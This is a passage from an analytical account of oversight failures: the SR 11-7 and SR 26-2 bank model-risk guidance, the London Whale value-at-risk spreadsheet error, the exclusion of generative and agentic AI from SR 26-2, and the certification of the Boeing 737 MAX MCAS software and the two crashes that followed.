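Goldman Sachs and UBS had each decided for themselves how closely to check their mortgage securities. In April 2011, after the crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on how banks should check their models. It deals with *model risk*, the danger of losing money on decisions that rest on a model. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The OCC had issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997, and the third federal bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

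SR 11-7 called for each bank to keep an inventory of its models, because risk staff cannot check a model they do not know about. An inventory can also show how many models depend on the same assumption or outside rating.

Validation of a model had three parts. In the conceptual check, reviewers assessed whether the design, assumptions and data suited the model's purpose. Ongoing monitoring tracked whether the model still worked as markets and the bank's business changed. The outcomes check compared the model's estimates with what later happened. UBS's value-at-risk model for AAA mortgage securities shows why the outcomes check was not enough by itself. The model was based on five calm years of prices, so it would have passed that check in 2006. A reviewer doing the conceptual check would have asked whether data from those years could show the effect of a fall in house prices.

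### Skill, independence and standing

SR 11-7 also called for *effective challenge*, which means criticism of a model by people with the skill to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. Each of these three qualities was missing in at least one of the earlier cases.

The Australian councils had nobody who could analyze a credit derivative, and the managers of at least one mortgage CDO business had no view of their own on correlation. Lack of skill was seldom the problem inside the large banks. LTCM's lenders employed people who could have examined the fund, and the banks' own modelers knew the faults of the Gaussian copula.

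Independence was scarcer. S&P's fee came from the bank whose notes it was rating, and some executives at Bear Stearns had their own money in LTCM. The risk controllers who checked CDO traders were formally separate from them, but they judged the traders' hedges with the same Gaussian copula as everyone else, so they would probably miss mistakes in the assumptions they shared with the traders.

Some of the worst failures happened because the people who saw problems lacked the authority to act on them. The specialists who found a correlation of about 0.8 between mortgage securities had no responsibility for rating mortgage CDOs, and they never wrote up the result. S&P's analysts complained to one another about the CPDO ratings while the agency went on issuing them. A reviewer with the authority to delay a rating could have acted on either set of doubts.

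Effective challenge would have helped less with dangers that no single firm could see. Even the most skilled and powerful reviewers at a bank could not have counted the other funds that held LTCM's trades.

### The London Whale

Nine months after the guidance was issued, a new model came up for approval at JPMorgan Chase, whose modelers had devised base correlation. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives. One of the unit's traders in London had positions so big that other traders called him the London Whale.

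In January 2012 the unit was exceeding its limit on value-at-risk, the estimated worst loss at a given level of confidence. It could reduce its positions, ask for a higher limit or measure the risk differently. At the end of the month, the bank approved a new value-at-risk model that a modeler in London had been working on. The unit's reported value-at-risk then fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It fell even though the traders were adding to their positions.

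The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, as quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Someone had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet and paste it into the next. The model's reviewers learned this before they approved it, so they had a clear sign of trouble. The task force also found that the bank had not tested the model properly.

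The modeler reported to a trader, who emailed him on 23 January telling him to keep up the pressure on the people reviewing the model. Their approval would help the trader's own unit get back under its limit.

Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an unsigned case study, describes an error in one of the spreadsheets, where a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. Suppose the annual cost of insuring a company's debt rises from 1.00 to 1.10 percent. The change of 0.10 is a rise of 9.5 percent when divided by the average of the two figures, 1.05, but only 4.8 percent when divided by their sum, 2.10. The sum is always twice the average, so the formula halved every change it calculated and made the market look half as volatile as it was.

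If every price in the portfolio had gone through that formula, the error alone would have halved value-at-risk. That matches the size of the reported fall, but the error may not have caused all of it, since the new model differed from the old one in other ways. *Case 088* says that people disputed whether the error was an accident. An accident is plausible because the system depended on copying and pasting. Even an accidental error could have survived, because the people closest to the model wanted a lower number and had little reason to question one.

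On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the quarter, according to an SEC order. In that day's quarterly report, management stated that the bank's disclosure controls were effective. The loss eventually grew to at least $6.2 billion, according to the Senate subcommittee. The bank could absorb it because it still earned a record $21.3 billion that year.

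### What the review missed

A reviewer could have checked the faulty formula with just a calculator, by working out one price change and comparing the answer with the spreadsheet's.

Comparing the model's estimates with actual results could have revealed the problem without anyone opening the spreadsheet. The bank measured value-at-risk at 95 percent confidence, so losses should have exceeded the estimate on about 5 trading days in 100. If profits follow a bell curve and the estimate is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 21 days in 100. Over 60 trading days, that is roughly 12 days instead of 3. A reviewer who ran the new model on a few months of past data would probably have noticed, if the model was otherwise accurate.

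The reviewers were a separate group from the traders, so the check looked independent. *Case 088* argues that the reviewers considered whether the new model was defensible but gave too little weight to who had proposed it. The unit that the limit was supposed to restrain had initiated the change in how the bank measured compliance. The trader's email supports this reading. A reviewer who knew the unit was over its limit had good reason to demand an explanation for the entire fall in reported risk before approving the model.

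According to the finance magazine CFO, the task force found that some risk managers in the unit did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The task force also said that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". He relied on a chain of trust like those Hardwig describes, in which nobody had checked the arithmetic.

A correct model might not have prevented the loss. The $6.2 billion loss was about 47 times the $132 million that the old model showed, because value-at-risk covers one fairly bad day, not months of losses on a position too big to sell. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and people who had ignored those warnings might have ignored another. Still, the old figure would have kept the unit over a limit that senior managers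 watched, at a time when the traders were expanding the portfolio.

JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, lists the recommendations of the board's own review. The review said the board should tell managers clearly what it expected of risk staff in "capabilities, stature, and independence". These are the three requirements of effective challenge under slightly different names. Directors were also to receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on breaches of significant limits, and a board committee would have to approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. That last change directly protects the officer's standing, since a risk officer whom the chief executive can dismiss alone is less free to disagree. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million.

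Two days before the bank published these findings, it accepted formal orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, the two agencies that wrote SR 11-7.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors withdrew SR 11-7 and issued a shorter text, SR 26-2. They attribute the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modeling. They say they aim to fit the checking to the risk, so that a bank spends the most effort on complex models that affect large sums or important decisions.

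The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the core of the older approach. It covers model inventories, checks of each model's concept and outcomes, monitoring of models in use, and effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and influence. The supervisors also warn that a sound model can be dangerous if a bank misuses it, and that serious risk can remain after rigorous validation.

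Regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually complex or widespread, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The previous guidance applied to banks of every size, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some had been treating it as a list of fixed duties.

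The new text also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization." The supervisors cite existing regulations for this, so the statement applies their general policy on guidance and is not a special exemption for models. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

SR 26-2 requires examiners to tie their criticism to a legal violation or an unsafe practice. There is a reasonable case for this limit. JPMorgan put its new model through a formal review and approved it anyway, so requiring a review does not guarantee a good one. But LTCM's lenders failed to follow even their own written standards when a profitable customer was involved. A reviewer who wants to delay a trader's model has a stronger argument if examiners can fault the bank for skipping the check. Under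 SR 26-2, they may have no grounds to do so until the model loses money, because a bad model may look safe before then.

Two provisions of SR 26-2 bear on a case like the London Whale. The first says that validation should generally come before a model's first use, but that an "urgent business need" can justify using the model sooner, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A trading unit that has exceeded its risk limit will feel such a need. The second excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", from the definition of a model. JPMorgan's model would still have qualified, because it used statistical theory to estimate risk. But its critical error was in a simple division, and a bank that read the exclusion carelessly might check the theory but not the spreadsheets that implemented it.

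### Models whose code the bank never sees

Many banks buy models, data or parameter values from outside firms, which may regard their code, data and methods as trade secrets. SR 26-2 says the same principles still apply to these products. The bank should learn how the product works and what data was used to develop it, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing its results with actual outcomes.

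A bank can do the last of these without the seller's help, but the events may include only years of rising house prices. To judge how a vendor's mortgage model would perform if prices fell, the bank needs to know what the model assumes about house prices, but it may not need the code. First Pacific Advisors learned the crucial assumption in Fitch's mortgage model by asking on a telephone call. If a vendor refuses to answer, the bank can decline to buy the model, as some firms declined to lend to LTCM.

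When a model is hard to analyze theoretically, the supervisors suggest alternatives such as comparing it with other models. This can expose an unusual model, but not an error that a whole market shares. For example, a bank using a standard Gaussian copula would have compared very well with other banks in the Totem survey.

### Generative and agentic AI

The third footnote of SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text and computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking a series of actions. The supervisors describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine its controls on any tool outside the guidance. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates a borrower's chance of default.

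Whether the guidance applies depends on the technology used rather than the decision at stake. It applies when bank staff follow a statistical model's scores for loan applications. If they follow recommendations from a language model that has read the same applications, the bank must work out its own controls, even though the borrowers and possible losses are the same. The language model may also be harder to check, because it can give different answers to the same question and nobody can list its assumptions.

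*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that supervisors have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps in coverage. The guidance does leave concerns about AI unresolved, but the growth in lawsuits is weak evidence of danger to banks, because generative AI was hardly used in 2021 and almost any count would have risen steeply from there.

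Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the supervisors. It argues that they left these systems out because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. It says that SR 11-7 was meant to protect banks from bad models, whereas its replacement also accounts for what a bank can lose by not using models.

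Rapid technological change is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to leave out effective challenge, which does not depend on any particular technology. A bank can ask whether the person reviewing an AI agent understands it, gains from its approval and has the power to stop it. SR 26-2 does not prevent a bank from asking these questions, and the footnote's reference to governance gives it a reason to ask them. However, that reference does not give examiners a standard for judging the answers.

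In April 2026 the OCC said the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request invites banks and others to comment but does not impose any duty.

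## The 737 MAX flight-control software, 2011 to 2019

An American manufacturer cannot deliver an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, but the FAA leaves much of the examining to the manufacturer's own employees. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight controls included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people had died.

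Two inquiries examined the records of Boeing and the FAA in detail. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after obtaining about 600,000 pages of documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

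### New engines on a 1967 airframe

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response. The company decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The 737 sits low because passengers in the 1960s often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. The new engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher.

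This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls, and the aircraft falls. FAA rules require a smooth response from the controls as the angle increases. But in a tight, high-speed test turn, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled it back. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, the company turned to software that would push the nose down.

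The 737 MAX may not have been dangerous without MCAS. JATR concluded that the aircraft might have failed the handling rules without it, but panel members noted no unsafe conditions when they tried the high-speed turns in a simulator with MCAS off. They were less sure about the aircraft's natural behavior near a low-speed stall and asked the FAA to review it. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the purpose of MCAS as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

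Boeing had a commercial reason to want that consistency. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who move from one version of an aircraft to another. Level B can be a computer course with a self-test, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. One of Boeing's design objectives for the MAX was that 737 NG pilots would need no more than Level B training. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the program's chief engineer, told senior colleagues that changes caused by MCAS could put this objective at risk.

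### How MCAS worked

The tail of a 737 has a small wing called the horizontal stabilizer, with a hinged surface, the elevator, along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column. An electric motor can tilt the whole stabilizer, normally to *trim* the aircraft, which means keeping the nose steady without constant pressure on the column. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevator, and the pilots can no longer hold the nose up with the column.

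MCAS could operate when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A vane on the side of the aircraft's nose measured the angle of attack, and if the reading rose above a threshold, MCAS used the stabilizer motor to tilt the stabilizer and push the nose down. In the version the FAA certified, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so the full movement took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt and reverse the movement with trim switches on their control columns, which also reset MCAS. If the reading was still above the threshold about five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again and could move the stabilizer by up to another 2.5 degrees.

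When the reading is accurate, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and MCAS stops. But if a broken vane gives a false high reading, the reading stays high after the nose is lowered, and the cycle continues. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots bring it back only 1.5 degrees before releasing the switches, the stabilizer is 4 degrees out of position after four cycles, even though the pilots responded every time.

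To stop MCAS permanently, the pilots had to recognize that the stabilizer was moving when it should not have been and use two switches to cut power to its motor. They then had to move the stabilizer by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim, so pilots who cut the power late might not be able to turn it.

The 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. This reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands after each reset are the first two safety issues in the FAA's (2021) summary of its review of the aircraft.

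Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the Air Force's KC-46 refueling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, with limited power. Pilots could stop it just by pulling back on the column, which they would do instinctively if the nose dropped.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS on the 737 MAX was originally much weaker. It operated only when speed, angle of attack and g-force were all unusually high. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, which takes just over two seconds at 0.27 degrees a second. A broken angle-of-attack vane alone could not have triggered it in level flight, because the g-force would have been too low.

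In early 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, because a stabilizer has less effect in slower air and has to move farther. An aircraft approaching a stall in level flight experiences only normal gravity, so MCAS could no longer require a high g-force to activate. As a result, one false reading could now trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb after takeoff and move the stabilizer four times as far as before.

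Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Teal later told House committee staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had the authority to reject the design but lacked the information that would have given him a reason to.

JATR found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revised from 737 NG versions. Boeing gave the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis but kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal documents. JATR also found that this information reached the FAA too late to influence the design.

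### The four-second assumption

Engineers grade a possible failure by its effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and worse failures must be rarer. Boeing graded a simple loss of MCAS as minor and set its maximum probability at one in 1,000. It graded the most serious case of unwanted activation as hazardous, which allows a probability of at most one in 10 million per flight hour. A catastrophic failure must be rarer than one in a billion, and certification standards do not allow any single fault to cause it, so a catastrophic grade would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

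Boeing met the one-in-10-million limit partly by counting the probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, which it put at one in 1,000. It multiplied this by the probability of an MCAS malfunction, so MCAS could malfunction as often as once in 10,000 hours and still pass. JATR said this was not standard practice, because the guidance Boeing used was meant for choosing flight tests. Relying on the one-in-1,000 figure was also risky for sensor faults, since a vane can break at any time and a false reading could activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

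The hazard grade also depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a simulated malfunction, often one second to recognize it and three to react. Manufacturers used the same figures to predict what airline pilots would do. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing assumed the pilots could easily overcome.

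JATR found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure dated to at least 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to correct it, but an airline pilot on a routine flight does not. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the abnormal event.

Boeing had its own evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In a July 2015 document, Boeing recorded that a typical response took about four seconds, but that a response of over 10 seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. It repeated this in later versions up to 2018.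 According to the House committee, Boeing never shared the test result with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and no specific rule required it to.

The one slow response came from a professional test pilot in a simulator, while MCAS was still limited to high-speed flight. It could have been an outlier, and Boeing's engineers may have seen it that way, but a reasonable next step would have been to test a group of ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was about to happen, with all the alarms that a broken vane would set off. JATR found that nobody had designed any tests of how pilots would interact with MCAS, because Boeing had not identified it as needing them.

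### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

*Delegated certification* lets a manufacturer's staff approve parts of a design on the regulator's behalf. The FAA had granted this power to a unit of about 1,500 people at Boeing. Some of them, known as authorized representatives, made technical findings for the FAA while on Boeing's payroll. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program.

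Most aviation authorities delegate in some form because manufacturers have expertise that a regulator could hardly duplicate. JATR did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator supervised it properly. On the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated about 40 percent of the certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or 87 percent.

The FAA initially decided to review the documents most relevant to MCAS. In April 2015 it retained approval of the safety analysis for the stabilizer. Boeing submitted this analysis in November 2016, and the next month the FAA accepted it but delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a version of the safety analysis for the flight-control computer because it needed corrections, but at the same time authorized Boeing to approve the document once Boeing had made them. The FAA certified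 the aircraft in March 2017.

Authorized representatives are supposed to protect the interests of the FAA and the public, and some raised the right questions. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016 an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

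The same month, a Boeing engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up badly out of trim. People close to the design had doubts about it, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. The doubts stayed inside Boeing because, as the House committee reports, the rules did not specifically require anyone to share them with the FAA.

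Representatives also had good reason to hesitate before going to the FAA. JATR found that they had to try to solve any problem within Boeing's unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify an approved method of showing compliance, and they had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. JATR also saw signs of undue pressure on them. In bank supervisors' terms, the representatives had the skill for effective challenge, but their independence and standing were doubtful.

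### What Boeing told the regulator

In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact." They decided to keep the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, an older 737 function that also moved the stabilizer. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

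Boeing told the House committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, including some that called it new, and that MCAS was technically part of the Speed Trim System. But JATR concluded that FAA engineers would not have learned key details about MCAS from the certification documents, such as its design, its inputs and the limits on its power.

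The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the MCAS redesign, as Courthouse News reported in 2020. The FAA's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the inspector general also found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the changes, including the large increase in MCAS's power to lower the nose.

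The FAA usually writes an *issue paper* when a design raises a question that the existing rules do not settle. It wrote 88 of them for the 737 MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. JATR thought the FAA would probably have required one if its engineers had understood the system, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the rules had not been written to cover. JATR also thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

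### Out of the flight manual

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA group responsible for pilot training to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and training material. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope," which described the old version much better than the new one. The FAA official did not know about the redesign and agreed to the request. The House committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign when he sent the email.

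In January 2017 Boeing also asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables that show pilots the differences between the 737 NG and the 737 MAX. JATR concluded that the FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of MCAS and therefore could not properly judge how much training pilots needed.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told Congress in October 2019 that the company had wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with details of its systems. That is sensible for a manual, since pilots cannot memorize everything. But in the 2013 minutes, the reason for avoiding attention to MCAS was the cost of new manuals and training. Pilots also need to know what a fault looks like if the safety of the design depends on their correcting it within four seconds.

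Pilots might have learned that MCAS existed from a warning light that Boeing included in an early cockpit design but then dropped. Boeing later said that an existing light for the Speed Trim System covered the same function. The dropped light would have come on only if MCAS had failed to work, so it would not have warned pilots of a false activation. Another alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed, but it did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft.

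Some airlines had received information about MCAS, but most of their pilots first learned of it after a crash.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang. One of its vanes gave a false high reading from the start. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, activating more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with his trim switches, but after he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too small to offset it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the recovery of the bodies.

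The crew faced several alarms at once, and nothing in their manual would have pointed them to MCAS. The Indonesian investigators noted that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for the Speed Trim System's, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

A different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They eventually cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely at their destination. Their flight showed that pilots could survive the failure, but their account of it did not make clear to the next pilots or the mechanics what had happened.

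The final Indonesian report, published on 25 October 2019, lists nine contributing factors (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). According to the report, the chain of events began with Boeing's design, but the accident would not have happened without other factors. These included errors in certification, maintenance and flying (Creedy 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). For example, a repair shop had set the vane's sensor wrongly, and the airline's mechanics did not catch the error when they installed the sensor.

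### The decision to keep flying

On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin reminding pilots what to do if the stabilizer moved by itself. The FAA made the procedure mandatory the next day in an emergency directive. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines by name on 10 November, after some asked for more information.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a software change the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over 45 years, in a fleet that would eventually number about 4,800. The estimate became public at a House hearing a year later. The FAA had decided to let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software because it believed its directive would control the risk until then.

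Officials who expected a permanent fix within months might have thought this acceptable partly because the risk over so short a period would have looked small. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 45 years, there would be one crash for every 14,400 aircraft-years of service. About 350 were then flying, so the chance of a crash in the next three months would have been roughly 0.6 percent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the fleet would take years to reach its full size, but it would still have looked small to those officials.

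However, the estimate was hard to reconcile with the aircraft's record. The 737 MAX had been carrying passengers for only 17 months, with a much smaller fleet for most of that time, and one had already crashed. That could have been extremely bad luck, or the estimate could have been far too low. The directive also assumed that pilots would recognize the fault quickly and respond correctly, an assumption that had just proved wrong. By December the FAA knew how MCAS worked, so ignorance of the design cannot explain the decision.

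JATR later recommended that the FAA review how it analyzes risk and chooses temporary measures after a fatal accident. Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, was much harsher, accusing Boeing and the FAA of having "gambled with public safety" between the crashes (House committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

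### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi in clear weather. Soon after takeoff, one of its vanes began giving a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down when the crew retracted the flaps. The crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim and flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand. They then evidently restored power to the motor, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

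Aviation authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days. The FAA was the last to do so, on 13 March.

Ethiopian investigators released their final report in December 2022. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the single probable cause they gave: repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by a false angle-of-attack reading, put the aircraft into a dive of 33,000 feet a minute. All ten contributing factors they listed concerned MCAS and Boeing.

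American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, objected to this. The Ethiopians left out of their report the comments of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, and the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. It believed the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the report omitted its evidence for this. The NTSB also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had given the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

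The French investigators agreed with the Ethiopian report's conclusions about MCAS's role but thought it should have said more about the crew's performance, especially between the loss of the vane and the first activation of MCAS (BEA, 2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation believed the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design.

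Both sides had interests to protect. The Ethiopian government owned the airline it was investigating, and the NTSB represented the country where the aircraft was built and certified. The American and French objections still deserve attention. The crew had received a warning that the Lion Air pilots had not, and their high speed made the manual trim wheel much harder to turn. An inquiry has to examine the crew's actions if other crews are to learn from them.

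The pilots' errors do not excuse the design, however. Boeing had relied on pilots to rescue the aircraft from a sensor fault, so it needed to examine how ordinary pilots err under stress as part of that failure condition. Two crews from different airlines failed to recover, the second after a worldwide warning. JATR similarly recommended that designers remove hazards where they can, so that safety depends less on pilots responding correctly.

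### What the FAA could not know, was not told and did not ask

The Republican leaders of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee said that the FAA had followed its certification process, but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate, as Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020) reports. The Democratic staff argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken. The two positions are compatible. JATR likewise found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules for deciding whether the 737 MAX needed an entirely new certificate. But those rules focused on the parts that had changed. The angle-of-attack vanes were the same as on the 737 NG, so the process did not prompt anyone to examine what would happen when a new system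 depended on them.

Very little about MCAS was beyond the FAA's understanding. An engineer could have worked out the danger with simple arithmetic if they knew that one vane controlled it, that it could activate repeatedly, and how fast and far it moved the stabilizer. Airline crews' reactions to a sudden set of alarms were harder to predict and could not be calculated, but testing a few dozen pilots in a simulator could have provided good evidence.

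Boeing did not tell the FAA several things the agency needed to know, including the 10-second simulator result and the questions Boeing's own representatives had raised. It also failed to submit documents on the increase in MCAS's power. The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual was working from an outdated description. In these respects Boeing obstructed the audit, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. The House committee found it difficult to say whether the omissions were deliberate or just poor judgment.

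But the FAA also failed to ask questions, accepting a fragmented description of a system that could move the most powerful control surface on the tail. Shortly before certification, it delegated approval of both safety analyses to Boeing, and its flight-test staff did not make sure that their colleagues knew about the redesign. It had also let manufacturers rely on a reaction time that nobody seemed able to justify. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the inspector general blamed limitations in the FAA's own guidance and processes for its "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

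JATR believed that more FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have produced a safer design. That is plausible, but another dispute over the same aircraft suggests that more involvement might not have been enough. FAA specialists worried that if an engine broke apart, the fragments could cut the cable that controls the rudder. At least six of them refused to endorse the method that managers had offered Boeing for showing that the design was acceptable, and in January 2017 an expert panel found that the method did not meet the minimum level of safety. Managers approved the design anyway, against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials, according to the House committee. The FAA's engineers had the information and understood it, but they did not have the authority to insist on a change.

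## The second examination of the 737 MAX, and why most unaudited aircraft are safe, 2019 to 2026

The grounding gave the FAA more control over the 737 MAX than it had used before the crashes. Airlines could not fly the aircraft until the agency approved Boeing's changes, and this time the agency made every finding about the changes to MCAS itself. The FAA (2020) reports that more than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full time on the review, spending over 60,000 hours in total. They ran about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. A board of experts who had taken no part in the original certification also reviewed the proposed fixes.

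### Two vanes and one activation

Boeing rewrote the software to deal with the three weaknesses of MCAS: it relied on one angle-of-attack vane, it could activate repeatedly, and it could overpower the elevator.

The flight-control computers now compare both vanes, and MCAS does not operate if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The vanes can disagree slightly in normal flight because of small differences in the sensors and in the airflow on each side of the nose, so a much lower limit would have switched MCAS off needlessly. A much higher one might have let a false reading through. With only two vanes, the software cannot identify which one is wrong, but it does not need to because it can switch MCAS off. The aircraft needs MCAS to meet the rules on how heavy the controls feel, but tests by Boeing and the FAA confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behavior met the rules with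 or without it.

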